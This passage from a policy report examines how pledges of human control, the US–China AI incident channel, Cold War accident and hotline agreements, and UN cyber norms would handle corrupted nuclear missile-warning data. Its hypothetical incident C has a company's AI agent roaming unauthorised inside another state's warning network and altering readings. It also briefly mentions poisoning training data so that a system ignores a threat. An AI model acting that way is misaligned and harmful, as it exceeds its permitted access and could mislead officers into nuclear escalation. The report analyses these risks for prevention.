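Critics can reply that Petrov's false alarm was an accident, and that it looked implausible because nobody had designed it to look plausible. An intruder who knew the story would show more than five missiles and could wait for a crisis. RSIS points out that this kind of manipulation can be subtle and may go unnoticed until a crisis begins. Someone who poisoned a system's training data could also train it to ignore a particular threat, and the officers would then have no alarm to question.

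People may also judge less well when their information comes from AI. Besides automation bias, RSIS points to the shortage of real data for training or testing such software, so a system that did well in simulations might still fail in use. Human control did not stop the American military from acting on the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026.

The critics have the better argument about cyberattacks, because a pledge of human control does not guarantee that leaders will have a second source to check their data against. A person can catch false data only if something else contradicts it, such as another sensor, a call to the radar station or a denial from the other side. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the separate sensors probably did more to prevent a disaster than anyone's intuition.

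The pledge is still useful, because an intruder who corrupted the data would also have to deceive a person who may be suspicious and has every reason to hope that the alarm is false. Without that person, the corrupted data could cause a launch directly. Fausto acknowledges that AI might also identify threats more accurately, so the best arrangement could combine better software with people who can check it.

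RSIS notes that governments still have to define "control" and "oversight", and to work out how anyone could hold them accountable when their command systems are so secret. Governments could decide that a leader is in control only if officers can check an assessment against the original sensor readings. Under that definition, a state that let its officers lose access to those readings would break its pledge even if a person still gave the order. No nuclear-armed state has accepted this definition in the three pledges.

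### Applying the pledge to the test incidents

The pledges would help most in incident A, where an outside state poses as the victim's rival. If the victim's leaders still make the decision to use nuclear weapons themselves, they can listen to the rival's denial and wait for better evidence. The rival may also be a little less afraid of an automatic response, and so less tempted to strike first. But the pledges do not create a channel for the denial or require the state that carried out the attack to stop or confess.

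The pledges offer even less against a criminal or terrorist group. The Assembly's reference to "unauthorized use" could cover terrorists who sent a forged launch order, but the operative paragraphs do not ask a government to act against a group on its territory. In incident B, the attackers corrupt the warning data rather than send an order, which leaves the decision to the officials who are supposed to make it.

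Incident C closely fits the wording of resolution 80/23. An AI agent that nobody sent would be inside a nuclear command system, changing what officers see, with no human controlling it. This is close to what the Assembly feared, except that the AI would belong to a private company rather than the country with the weapons. The Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on their own systems. The resolution contains no instructions on whom a company should call if it finds its agent in someone else's system.

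## The 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. If an American company found its agent inside a Chinese warning system, or a Chinese company found its agent inside an American one, the company's government could use the channel to alert the other government. The channel is a political commitment, and the two governments have published only a few sentences about it. By mid-November they had not said which incidents count, who would answer or what a country should do when it receives a warning.

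### How the proposal came about

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

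Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. The Americans at first emphasised misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported from the summit that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models.

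By September, the concerns also included swarms of agents acting undetected for months and a possible future Chinese model able to conduct cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a further concern, raised by a group of American and Chinese security experts whose meetings inform the official talks. The group urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves one government only minutes to decide whether the other has attacked.

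Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent officially proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security at talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen that issue most.

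### Two summaries of one summit

Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The public record of the arrangement consists mainly of this fact sheet and a separate Chinese summary.

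*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions. In the American version, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese version, they "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI "must be kept under human control".

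The US term "superintelligence" and the Chinese term "AI" differ less than they seem to, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than people, a definition that would exclude from the channel every AI agent that broke into a network in 2026. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but China's foreign ministry continued to write about a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An official could use the two names as an excuse not to report something, but they would hardly stop a government that wanted to warn the other.

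The two versions differ more in the measures they contain. "Misuse and abuse" would naturally cover a criminal group that uses a model to attack someone's network, while an "incident" could also be an accident. The American text includes a way to pass on a warning. The Chinese sentences Lonergan quotes are about dialogue and prevention and do not mention a channel for incidents, so the public evidence that Beijing accepted such a channel comes largely from Washington.

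The US government's own statements were inconsistent. On 3 October, a week after the fact sheet, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. The most likely explanation is that the presidents had accepted the idea and left the procedure for later. If so, they had agreed in September to set up a channel, and work on it had barely begun.

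### A warning line run by trade officials

The Treasury leads the American side. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside a new Board of Trade and other economic initiatives, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

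This has some advantages. Trade officials from the two countries meet often, and Bessent and He have access to their presidents, who had met three times in 2026 by November and planned to meet again in Miami in December. Officials are also less likely to forget a channel they already use than one kept for emergencies.

Economic officials are an odd choice to handle a false missile alarm, though. Stanciuc names four officials at the New York talks: the treasury secretary, the US trade representative, a vice premier and a trade negotiator. None of them runs a missile warning system. A message that certain radar readings were false would have to travel from one country's economic officials to the other's, and then to a military command centre, while officers had only minutes to respond. Neither government has published a procedure for getting the message from its economic officials to the command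 centre.

Trade disputes could also interrupt the AI talks. The presidents met again in November even though the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips days earlier. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts were concerned the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal would strain relations.

Bessent's speech gives the most detailed public description of the channel. If something serious happened with one country's models, that country's government could use the line to warn the other without delay, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*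 (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identifies three things that neither government had made public a week later:

- **The threshold.** A "serious" incident could mean a break-in that steals files, one that alters them, or only one that endangers lives. An AI agent that has merely entered a military network might meet one government's test and fail the other's.
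- **The staff.** A line that officials answer at any hour is very different from an email address that someone checks on weekdays.
- **The response.** The country that receives a warning might be expected to acknowledge it, disconnect a system, hold back its forces or do nothing in particular.

Some of this may exist in private, since governments have good reason not to publish a crisis line's telephone number. But if the threshold for reporting is also kept secret from AI companies, they can't tell which incidents to report.

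### What happened in November

The White House had promised another exchange by November, but as of 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the new dialogue, so the governments may count it as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

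The main result was another statement about human control. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would cover an analyst who uses software to sort satellite images. In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers only the start of a large operation, though it extends beyond the nuclear decisions in the Biden–Xi statement of 2024.

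Neither version would do much about corrupted warning data because, as with the earlier pledges, a person can approve an operation based on false information. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. In the published account of his remarks, he did not announce a threshold for incidents, a contact point or an opening date for the channel.

One report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), goes further and describes an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it doesn't explain what they are. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and "minimum guardrails" may be only a loose description of the promise on human involvement.

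In Shenzhen, Trump publicly opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". These objections make it less likely that Washington would open the channel to other nuclear powers or turn it into a treaty, though they do not rule out a telephone line between the two capitals.

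### How to judge the channel

Lonergan proposes treating the arrangement as a voluntary confidence-building measure that could reduce the risk of accidental escalation, and argues that it would be a mistake to judge it as arms control. It does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks both governments have a reason to want such a measure, because they are competing to put AI into their armed forces while worrying about how it could affect nuclear decisions.

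This is a fair standard, and it answers the complaint that the channel cannot punish anyone. An officer who needs to know whether an attack is real has no immediate use for a penalty. But even a voluntary confidence-building measure has to reduce uncertainty during a crisis, and the channel can't do that because it lacks a known contact or an agreed type of message.

Christopher LaRoche made a related criticism in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes summarises. He cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, and argued that the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents are serious enough to report or on what each side should do after a report. Even with a communication line, one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

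LaRoche's point seems right, at least for the most dangerous cases. A reluctant official can use the current vagueness to keep quiet, and the country receiving an unusual message cannot tell whether it is routine or an emergency. A defender of the vagueness could answer that a strict definition would take years to negotiate and would leave out whatever happened next, while a loose one lets a worried official call about anything. The two governments could agree on a very short list of incidents, starting with any AI system found in a network that serves nuclear forces, and leave the rest open.

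### The three test incidents

In incident A, an outside state corrupts the warning data and poses as the victim's rival. Under Bessent's description, each government reports incidents involving its own models. If the United States were the victim and the evidence pointed to China, China would therefore have nothing to report and might not know that anything was wrong. Nothing published would prevent American officials from using the line to ask, but China has made no public promise to answer, and the attacker, as a third party, has made no promises.

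The channel could still help if the two governments had used it honestly before, because a denial is more credible from a country that has previously admitted embarrassing accidents than from one that has never admitted any. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have warned that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like intentional escalation where distrust is already deep. A record of honest reports would therefore be valuable, but it would take years to build. The channel would not help if India were attacked and Pakistan appeared responsible, because neither country belongs to it.

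Incident B, which involves a criminal or terrorist group, fits the stated aims of the talks better. According to Brown, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that the talks had covered non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats. China's summary also calls for preventing misuse. But neither government has publicly promised to arrest or hand over such a group, which may well be based in a country outside the arrangement.

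Incident C is the best match for the channel. The talks covered uncontrolled AI agents, and an American company's agent that strayed into China's warning network would be an incident involving an American model under almost any definition. The weak point is that the Treasury has to learn of the incident before it can warn Beijing, and the published descriptions of the channel place no duty on companies to report one. Bessent said in the same interview that even the government's reviews of new models were voluntary. OpenAI took 83 days to email the Australian agency its agent had breached, which suggests how slow companies can be to report.

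### Whose model is it?

Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is hard to apply to an openly released model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. The developer usually can't see what users do with it and can't switch it off. Brookings lists the treatment of open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to settle.

A gang in a third country could download a Chinese model, remove its safety training and use it to break into an American warning network. China should give notice if the model belongs to the country whose company made it, but neither government has anything to report if it belongs to whoever is running it.

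Bessent's other remarks suggest that Washington would prefer the first reading. He complained on *The Axios Show* about Chinese models that are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, have no guardrails and "can be imported anywhere in the world". Beijing would have reason to resist, since it would become responsible for the actions of people it cannot identify. But it may be moving towards accepting some responsibility for the spread of its technology. According to EconoTimes, Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because AI might escape control or spread improperly.

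In the first hours, the choice between these readings would hardly matter, because China could not report a break-in it didn't know about and the Americans would probably notice it first. It would then be useful for the United States to message China, asking for technical help and making clear that it did not assume China had attacked it. Bessent's description does not provide for such a message. The same kind of message would be needed in incident A, because an outside state could frame China by using a Chinese model.

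### Would either side admit it?

If the US or Chinese government learned that one of its companies' AI agents was inside the other's military network, it would have strong reasons to stay silent. Reporting the intrusion would lead the rival to close the weakness the agent had found, which the government's own intelligence services might want to use. The rival might also take the report for a cover story, since a state whose spies had been caught would also say that its software had got out by accident.

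The victim would also have reasons to stay silent. American officials could not ask whether an intruder was Chinese without revealing that someone had broken into their warning system and that they did not know who.

The argument for reporting an incident is that silence could be far more dangerous. If the rival's officers are seeing false missile tracks, they might decide to strike the country that knows the tracks are false. A government would therefore be most likely to report an accident by a civilian company that was already affecting the rival's warning data. It would be less likely to report an intrusion that had not yet disturbed anything, or one by a defence contractor, and it would almost certainly not report an operation by its own intelligence service.

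In a warning, a government could name the affected data link, say when the readings became unreliable and state that it had ordered no attack, without explaining how the agent got in. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, has suggested that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information. The two sides could agree on the form of such a message in advance and rehearse it, preferably with someone from each country's missile warning command taking part.

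## The nuclear accident and hotline agreements

The United States and Russia have had a duty to warn each other about interference with missile-warning systems since 1971, 55 years before Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The duty is in Article 3 of the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War (the Accidents Measures Agreement), which the United States signed with the Soviet Union. It applies whoever is responsible, so it would cover interference by an outside state, a criminal group or a stray AI agent. But almost no other pair of nuclear rivals has a similar duty, and a government that has just found an intruder in its warning system has reasons not to report it.

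### What the 1971 agreement requires

Article 1 requires each country to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. This gives governments a reason to keep intruders away from launch systems, but each government decides for itself what is necessary.

Article 2 requires the two countries to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must try to make it harmless or destroy it. The article would cover a terrorist group's seizure of a warhead, but not incident B, because the group there corrupts data and no weapon is close to detonating.

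Article 3 fits the test incidents much better. It requires the two countries to notify each other immediately when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". Either duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them.

Most of this wording is helpfully broad. Because "signs" are enough, a government must send the notice even without proof. "Related communications facilities" would include the cables and satellite links between a radar and a command centre, which are the target in all three incidents. The article doesn't specify a method or culprit. Feeding false readings into a data link is interference in the ordinary sense of the word, whether a person or an AI agent does it, although the negotiators in 1971 were probably thinking of jamming or sabotage.

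Decision-support software is harder to classify. A program that merges radar tracks is arguably part of the warning system, but one that sorts general intelligence reports probably isn't, even if officers consult it during an alarm.

The condition about war "between the two countries" is a more serious limit. If the outside state in incident A breaks into American warning data and poses as Russia, the United States has to notify Russia, which then learns that someone may be framing it. But if it poses as China, the danger is a war between the United States and China, so Article 3 doesn't require any notification.

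The article may apply broadly in incident C, because it refers to signs of interference with missile-warning systems without specifying whose signs or whose systems. If an American company told the US government that the company's agent was inside Russia's warning network, the government would know of interference with such a system and would arguably have to notify Moscow, even though Russia was the victim. The company would have no duty under the agreement to tell anyone.

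The agreement covers only notification. It does not forbid either country from interfering with the other's systems, and it would not require a government to arrest the hackers if it found them on its own territory.

### The 1985 understanding on third parties

In June 1985, American and Soviet officials signed a "common understanding" about the 1971 agreement. It is known as the understanding on incidents involving unauthorised third parties, such as terrorists. News coverage at the time was much vaguer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* mentions neither terrorists nor third parties, and quotes an American official as saying that this understanding and another on missile defence "break no new ground".

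According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger proposed in April 1983 that the world's nations agree to consult if a terrorist group caused a nuclear incident. President Reagan accepted the proposal the following month. An understanding with the Soviet Union alone would have been a modest version of the same idea.

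The official's description is plausible because Article 2 already covers "any other unexplained incident". That phrase is broad enough to include terrorists with a bomb, so an understanding about third parties could confirm the duty without adding to it. It would still be useful as a record that both governments accept that an outsider might cause a nuclear incident. But for a cyberattack on warning data, the victim would rely on Article 3, which covers third parties even without the 1985 text.

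### Is the agreement still in force?

*What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) listed both the 1971 agreement and a 1973 agreement as in force in January 2020. The 1971 agreement has no expiry date, and neither government has announced a withdrawal from it since. The 1973 agreement requires the two countries to consult urgently if their relations involve a risk of nuclear conflict.

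There is no well-known public example of a notice about interference under Article 3, although the advance notices that Article 4 requires for some missile launches became routine. There may have been no interference serious enough to report, or the governments may have dealt with it in secret. They have kept related arrangements quiet before. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a little-known protocol on the hotline, signed in September 1976, whose existence may have been secret at the time.

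### The hotline

An urgent notice under the 1971 agreement would normally go over the hotline. The two governments agreed on 20 June 1963 to set it up, and it began operating on 30 August as a dedicated teletype link (two connected machines that print typed messages), according to the Stanley Center (2020). The White House's *Installation and Operation of the Direct Communications Link* (1985), a directive Reagan signed, defines it as a permanent, rapid, reliable and private link between the heads of the two governments.

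The American terminal is in the National Military Command Center, where officers also assess missile warnings, so a message about corrupted data could originate close to the terminal. Saradzhyan reports that the two countries first used the line during the Six-Day War of 1967. By his account, Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, so there is a precedent for a message about cyber operations.

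The hotline is for heads of government, so a duty officer who finds a suspicious data link can't use it to contact the Kremlin directly.

### The risk reduction centres

A second line connects two offices staffed at all hours, one in the State Department and one in Russia's defence ministry. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces their origins. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START.

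Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the idea of the centres in the early 1980s, wanted something much closer to what the test incidents need. Their 1984 Senate resolution suggested five functions for the centres, two of which concerned third parties. The centres would discuss procedures for incidents in which a third party used nuclear weapons, and would keep the governments in close contact during threats caused by a third party.

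The Pentagon was wary, having warned in 1983 that a crisis centre could give the Soviet Union opportunities for espionage and disinformation, and could slow decisions when speed mattered most. The Soviet negotiators insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters, according to the CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite.

The centres that opened in April 1988 have the narrower job of exchanging the notices that other agreements require, and they have no role in managing crises, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*. The original list of notices includes missile launches under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement but not interference under Article 3. Either government may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, and these could include a warning of interference.

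The United States has used the line for a similar purpose. On 11 September 2001 it put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre explaining that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message is a good example of what a victim of incident B would need to send, because the attack had come from a non-state group and Russia could have misread the American response.

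Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a case from 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off Russia's early-warning system. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the officers watching the screens. President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is likely but not certain, because the centre would still have had to pass the notice on within the defence ministry.

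There is little public evidence that the centres prevented an escalation, but the line works. Operators at the two ends contact each other every two hours to test it, and American staff translate incoming messages immediately and send them to the agencies concerned.

### The cyber links of 2013

In June 2013 Obama and Putin extended these arrangements to cyber incidents. The American and Russian computer emergency teams were to exchange technical signs of attacks on critical systems. The risk reduction centres would carry messages about cyber incidents that either side might misunderstand, and a working group would discuss the subject.

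Saradzhyan lists the working group as suspended because of the Ukraine crisis, which began in 2014. The messages continued for a while, but there were few of them. The American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures showing 26 cyber notices between 2017 and 2022, counting both directions. That total also includes notices exchanged through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional body to which both countries belong.

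In 2023 the line between the centres was still open, and both governments had committed to using it for notices of ballistic missile launches. A message about a hacked warning system could therefore be sent over it, although its recipients may have had little practice with such messages. More recently, the two militaries agreed to re-establish a high-level dialogue, according to a US European Command announcement that The Moscow Times (2026) links to. This falls well short of reviving the cyber group.

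### What lapsed with New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally. Two provisions that received less attention than those limits matter more for interference by third parties.

Under Article X, each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification". These are the satellites and other equipment a country uses to check from a distance whether the other side is keeping to a treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* contains the full text.

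The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that this promise also gave each side confidence that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. Without it, analysts who see a warning satellite go blind could suspect that an attack is under way. If a third party had blinded the satellite, they would suspect the wrong country.

This argument is right about the direction of the change but probably overstates its size. The article protected equipment used for verification, so it is doubtful that it covered a satellite used only for early warning. A treaty promise would also have reassured few officers who thought missiles were on the way, but in calmer times it gave them one more reason to look for another explanation before blaming Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* makes the related point that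 standards set by arms control can survive without a legal obligation, and both countries could still choose to observe this one.

Operators at the risk reduction centres also get less practice than they used to. Article VII of New START required each country to report changes in its nuclear forces through the centres. They handled nearly 12,900 of these notices from 2017 to 2022, compared with the 26 about cyber incidents. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notices that June. The test messages continue, but operators now handle far fewer real notices than the several a day they once did.

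A narrower rule on interference remains in the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which took effect on 1 January 1990 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). The rule requires each country's armed forces to avoid interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), a country that detects such interference may inform the other, which must quickly end its activities if it finds they are the cause.

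This would be a sensible procedure for incident A, since the innocent rival could check and answer that it was not responsible. But the agreement covers only armed forces operating near each other in peacetime. Hackers can change a number on a screen from thousands of kilometres away, and they may not injure anyone or damage anything.

### Which nuclear rivals have an agreement

Most of these arrangements involve Russia. A British defence minister told Parliament in January 1985 that the United States, the United Kingdom and France all had agreements with the Soviet Union on accidental nuclear war and on hotlines (Hansard, 1985). The minister did not describe their terms, and an agreement about accidents need not require the parties to report interference with warning systems.

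India and Pakistan signed an agreement on nuclear weapons accidents in February 2007. Each must notify the other immediately of an accident with its own weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. Incident B, in which an intruder corrupts Indian radar data, would fall outside this main duty because it involves no accident with an Indian weapon. The agreement runs for five years at a time, so the two governments have to keep renewing it even when relations are bad. Relations were very bad in May 2025, when India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that, according to Perry World House, lasted days.

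The two countries also notify each other of ballistic missile tests and have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. That promise was meant to protect reactors and fuel plants, and applying it to a data link would require a loose reading.

China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia, and agreements from 1996 and 1997 that limit forces and exercises near their border. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine messages without constant oversight by senior officials. That habit of oversight is a poor fit for a system that depends on a duty officer sending a standard form.

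The table covers publicly known arrangements.

| Countries | Nuclear accident agreement | Other relevant arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Yes, including interference with warning systems | Hotline, risk reduction centres, launch notices |
| United Kingdom and Russia | Yes | Hotline |
| France and Russia | Yes | Hotline |
| India and Pakistan | Yes, for accidents with their own weapons | Notice of missile tests, ban on attacking nuclear installations |
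| China and Russia | No | Launch notices, limits on border forces |
| United States and China | No | AI incident channel, still without published procedures |
| China and India | No | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons |
| United States and North Korea | No | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons |

Some of the pairs of states most likely to misread each other have no accident agreement. Perry World House counts the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers", but only one of the three pairs among them has a duty to report interference.

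### Incident B between Washington and Moscow

Suppose a ransomware gang in a third country has broken into the data chain that carries American satellite and radar readings. It wants money, but its software also replays old test data. The times below are invented to show the order of events.

In a hypothetical case, screens at the National Military Command Center show missiles coming from Russia. Two minutes later, officers telephone a radar station and learn that its radar has detected nothing. By minute four, a technician has noticed that the readings on one link differ from those the ground station sent. Because these are signs of interference and the apparent attacker is Russia, the duty under Article 3 now applies, even though nobody knows who is responsible.

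At minute six, someone has to decide whether to send a notice. Using the hotline requires approval from top officials, and the president's staff are busy finding out whether the attack is real. Approval might take three minutes if officials have already prepared a standard text, but lawyers and intelligence officials will want to see a new one.

At minute nine, the United States tells Moscow in a message that it has found signs of interference with a missile-warning link, does not know the source and has not ordered an attack. Russian staff translate the message and take it to the General Staff. By minute 13, the General Staff may already have noticed American bomber crews starting their engines, as crews did during the false alarm of June 1980.

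The notice helps most in this case. The Americans learn nothing new from it, but it gives the Russians an innocent explanation for the bombers. The Russians could also postpone a missile test or keep their own bombers on the ground, to avoid adding a real signal to the false ones.

At minute 16, Moscow replies that it has launched nothing. Article 3 does not require a reply, although the 1973 duty to consult urgently probably does. The denial proves little by itself, because an attacker would also deny launching. Combined with a radar that detects no missiles, it gives the president another reason to wait. No missiles have landed by minute 30, when they should have.

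The gang is still inside the network, and the 1971 agreement offers no further help. It provides no way to find the gang, and the gang's home country isn't a party to it.

### The same half hour without an agreement

Suppose the gang has broken into China's warning network, and the missiles on the screens appear to come from India. Chinese officers make the same telephone calls and find the same mismatch by minute four. They have no duty to tell India and no dedicated line for doing so.

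They could still try the telephone lines that the two armies have for border incidents, or the Chinese ambassador could call the Indian foreign ministry. Norway also sent its 1995 notice to a foreign ministry, well before the launch, but it did not reach the warning officers. Here a message would have to get through in minutes, when the right official might be asleep.

Meanwhile, India may see Chinese missile units leaving their bases. Without an explanation, Indian commanders might disperse their own launchers as a precaution. Chinese satellites would then show real Indian movements that seemed to confirm the false warning, and officers inclined to dismiss it would have to reconsider. Separate sensors would still show no incoming missiles, but each side would now be reacting to something the other had really done, and correcting the original data would no longer be enough to calm them.

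### Why a victim might stay silent

Even between Washington and Moscow, the notice at minute nine is the least certain step because, like a question over the AI channel, it would reveal the break-in. A rival planning a first strike would benefit from knowing that American warning data were unreliable, so the notice is hardest to send in a crisis, when it would help most.

Governments also worry about how a rival will use news of an incident. On 13 November 1979, four days after simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's screens, the Soviet ambassador delivered a message of concern from Leonid Brezhnev. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) shows American officials preparing their NATO allies for the possibility that Moscow would publicise the incident to derail a decision, due on 12 December, to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

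In a memo of 16 November published by the National Security Archive (1979), a State Department official objected to the suspicion that Moscow had hidden political motives. The official pointed out that the United States would also worry if it heard that a false alert in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air. The official also complained of complacency about false alerts, which were not rare.

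A government can also stay silent without openly breaking Article 3. The duty to report applies only if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war, and the victim is the first to judge whether it could. A government that dismisses an alarm within five minutes can decide that there was never any risk and so nothing to report. Most alarms end quickly, so this may be the most common way to avoid the duty.

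The recipient might also suspect a cover story, and it would be foolish to relax its guard because of one message.

Yet the events of 1979 also show that silence may achieve little. Moscow knew about the false alarm within days, and the planes had been visible from the start. A victim that says nothing may keep the technical details of the break-in secret, but its rival can still see the bombers and will have to guess why they are moving. An existing duty to report makes the first message easier to send, because the sender can present it as a routine obligation rather than a confession. Without one, India and China would have to come up with both the message and the reason for sending it during the alarm.

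## The UN norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

Every nuclear-armed state has accepted the UN's eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, including China and India, which have no agreement on warning each other about interference with missile-warning systems. Under the norms, states should be careful about whom they blame for a cyberattack, not knowingly let hackers use their territory, and answer a victim's request for help. The norms are voluntary, and none mentions nuclear command. Binding international law gives a victim some ways to respond to an attack by another state, but fewer when the attacker is a gang or a company's AI agent.

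### The eleven norms of 2015

Experts from 20 governments agreed on the norms in June 2015, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only India and North Korea had no expert in the group. The General Assembly then called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by the report. None of the declarations on military AI has such wide support.

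| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible |
| (c) | Not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | Exchange information, help each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist uses |
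| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| (f) | Not unlawfully damage or impair critical infrastructure, or knowingly support others who do |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and requests to stop attacks coming from their own territory |
| (i) | Keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading |
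| (j) | Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share remedies |
| (k) | Not harm another state's cyber emergency teams, or use their own for attacks |

The norms do not forbid anything that international law permits. Ignoring a norm is not in itself illegal, although the same conduct may breach a separate legal duty. Two further UN groups reaffirmed the norms between 2018 and 2021 and began working on how to put them into practice (UNIDIR, 2026). One of these, a group of experts from 25 countries, wrote guidance on each norm, which the United Nations published in 2021.

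### Caution before blame

Norm (b) is the most relevant to incident A, in which an outside state poses as the victim's rival. Under the 2021 guidance, a victim should consider the attack's technical features, scale and impact, the wider context, and the results of any consultations with the other states involved. The experts also encouraged the victim and the suspected state to consult each other. If American officials suspected China, they would therefore have good reason to consult Beijing before reaching a conclusion.

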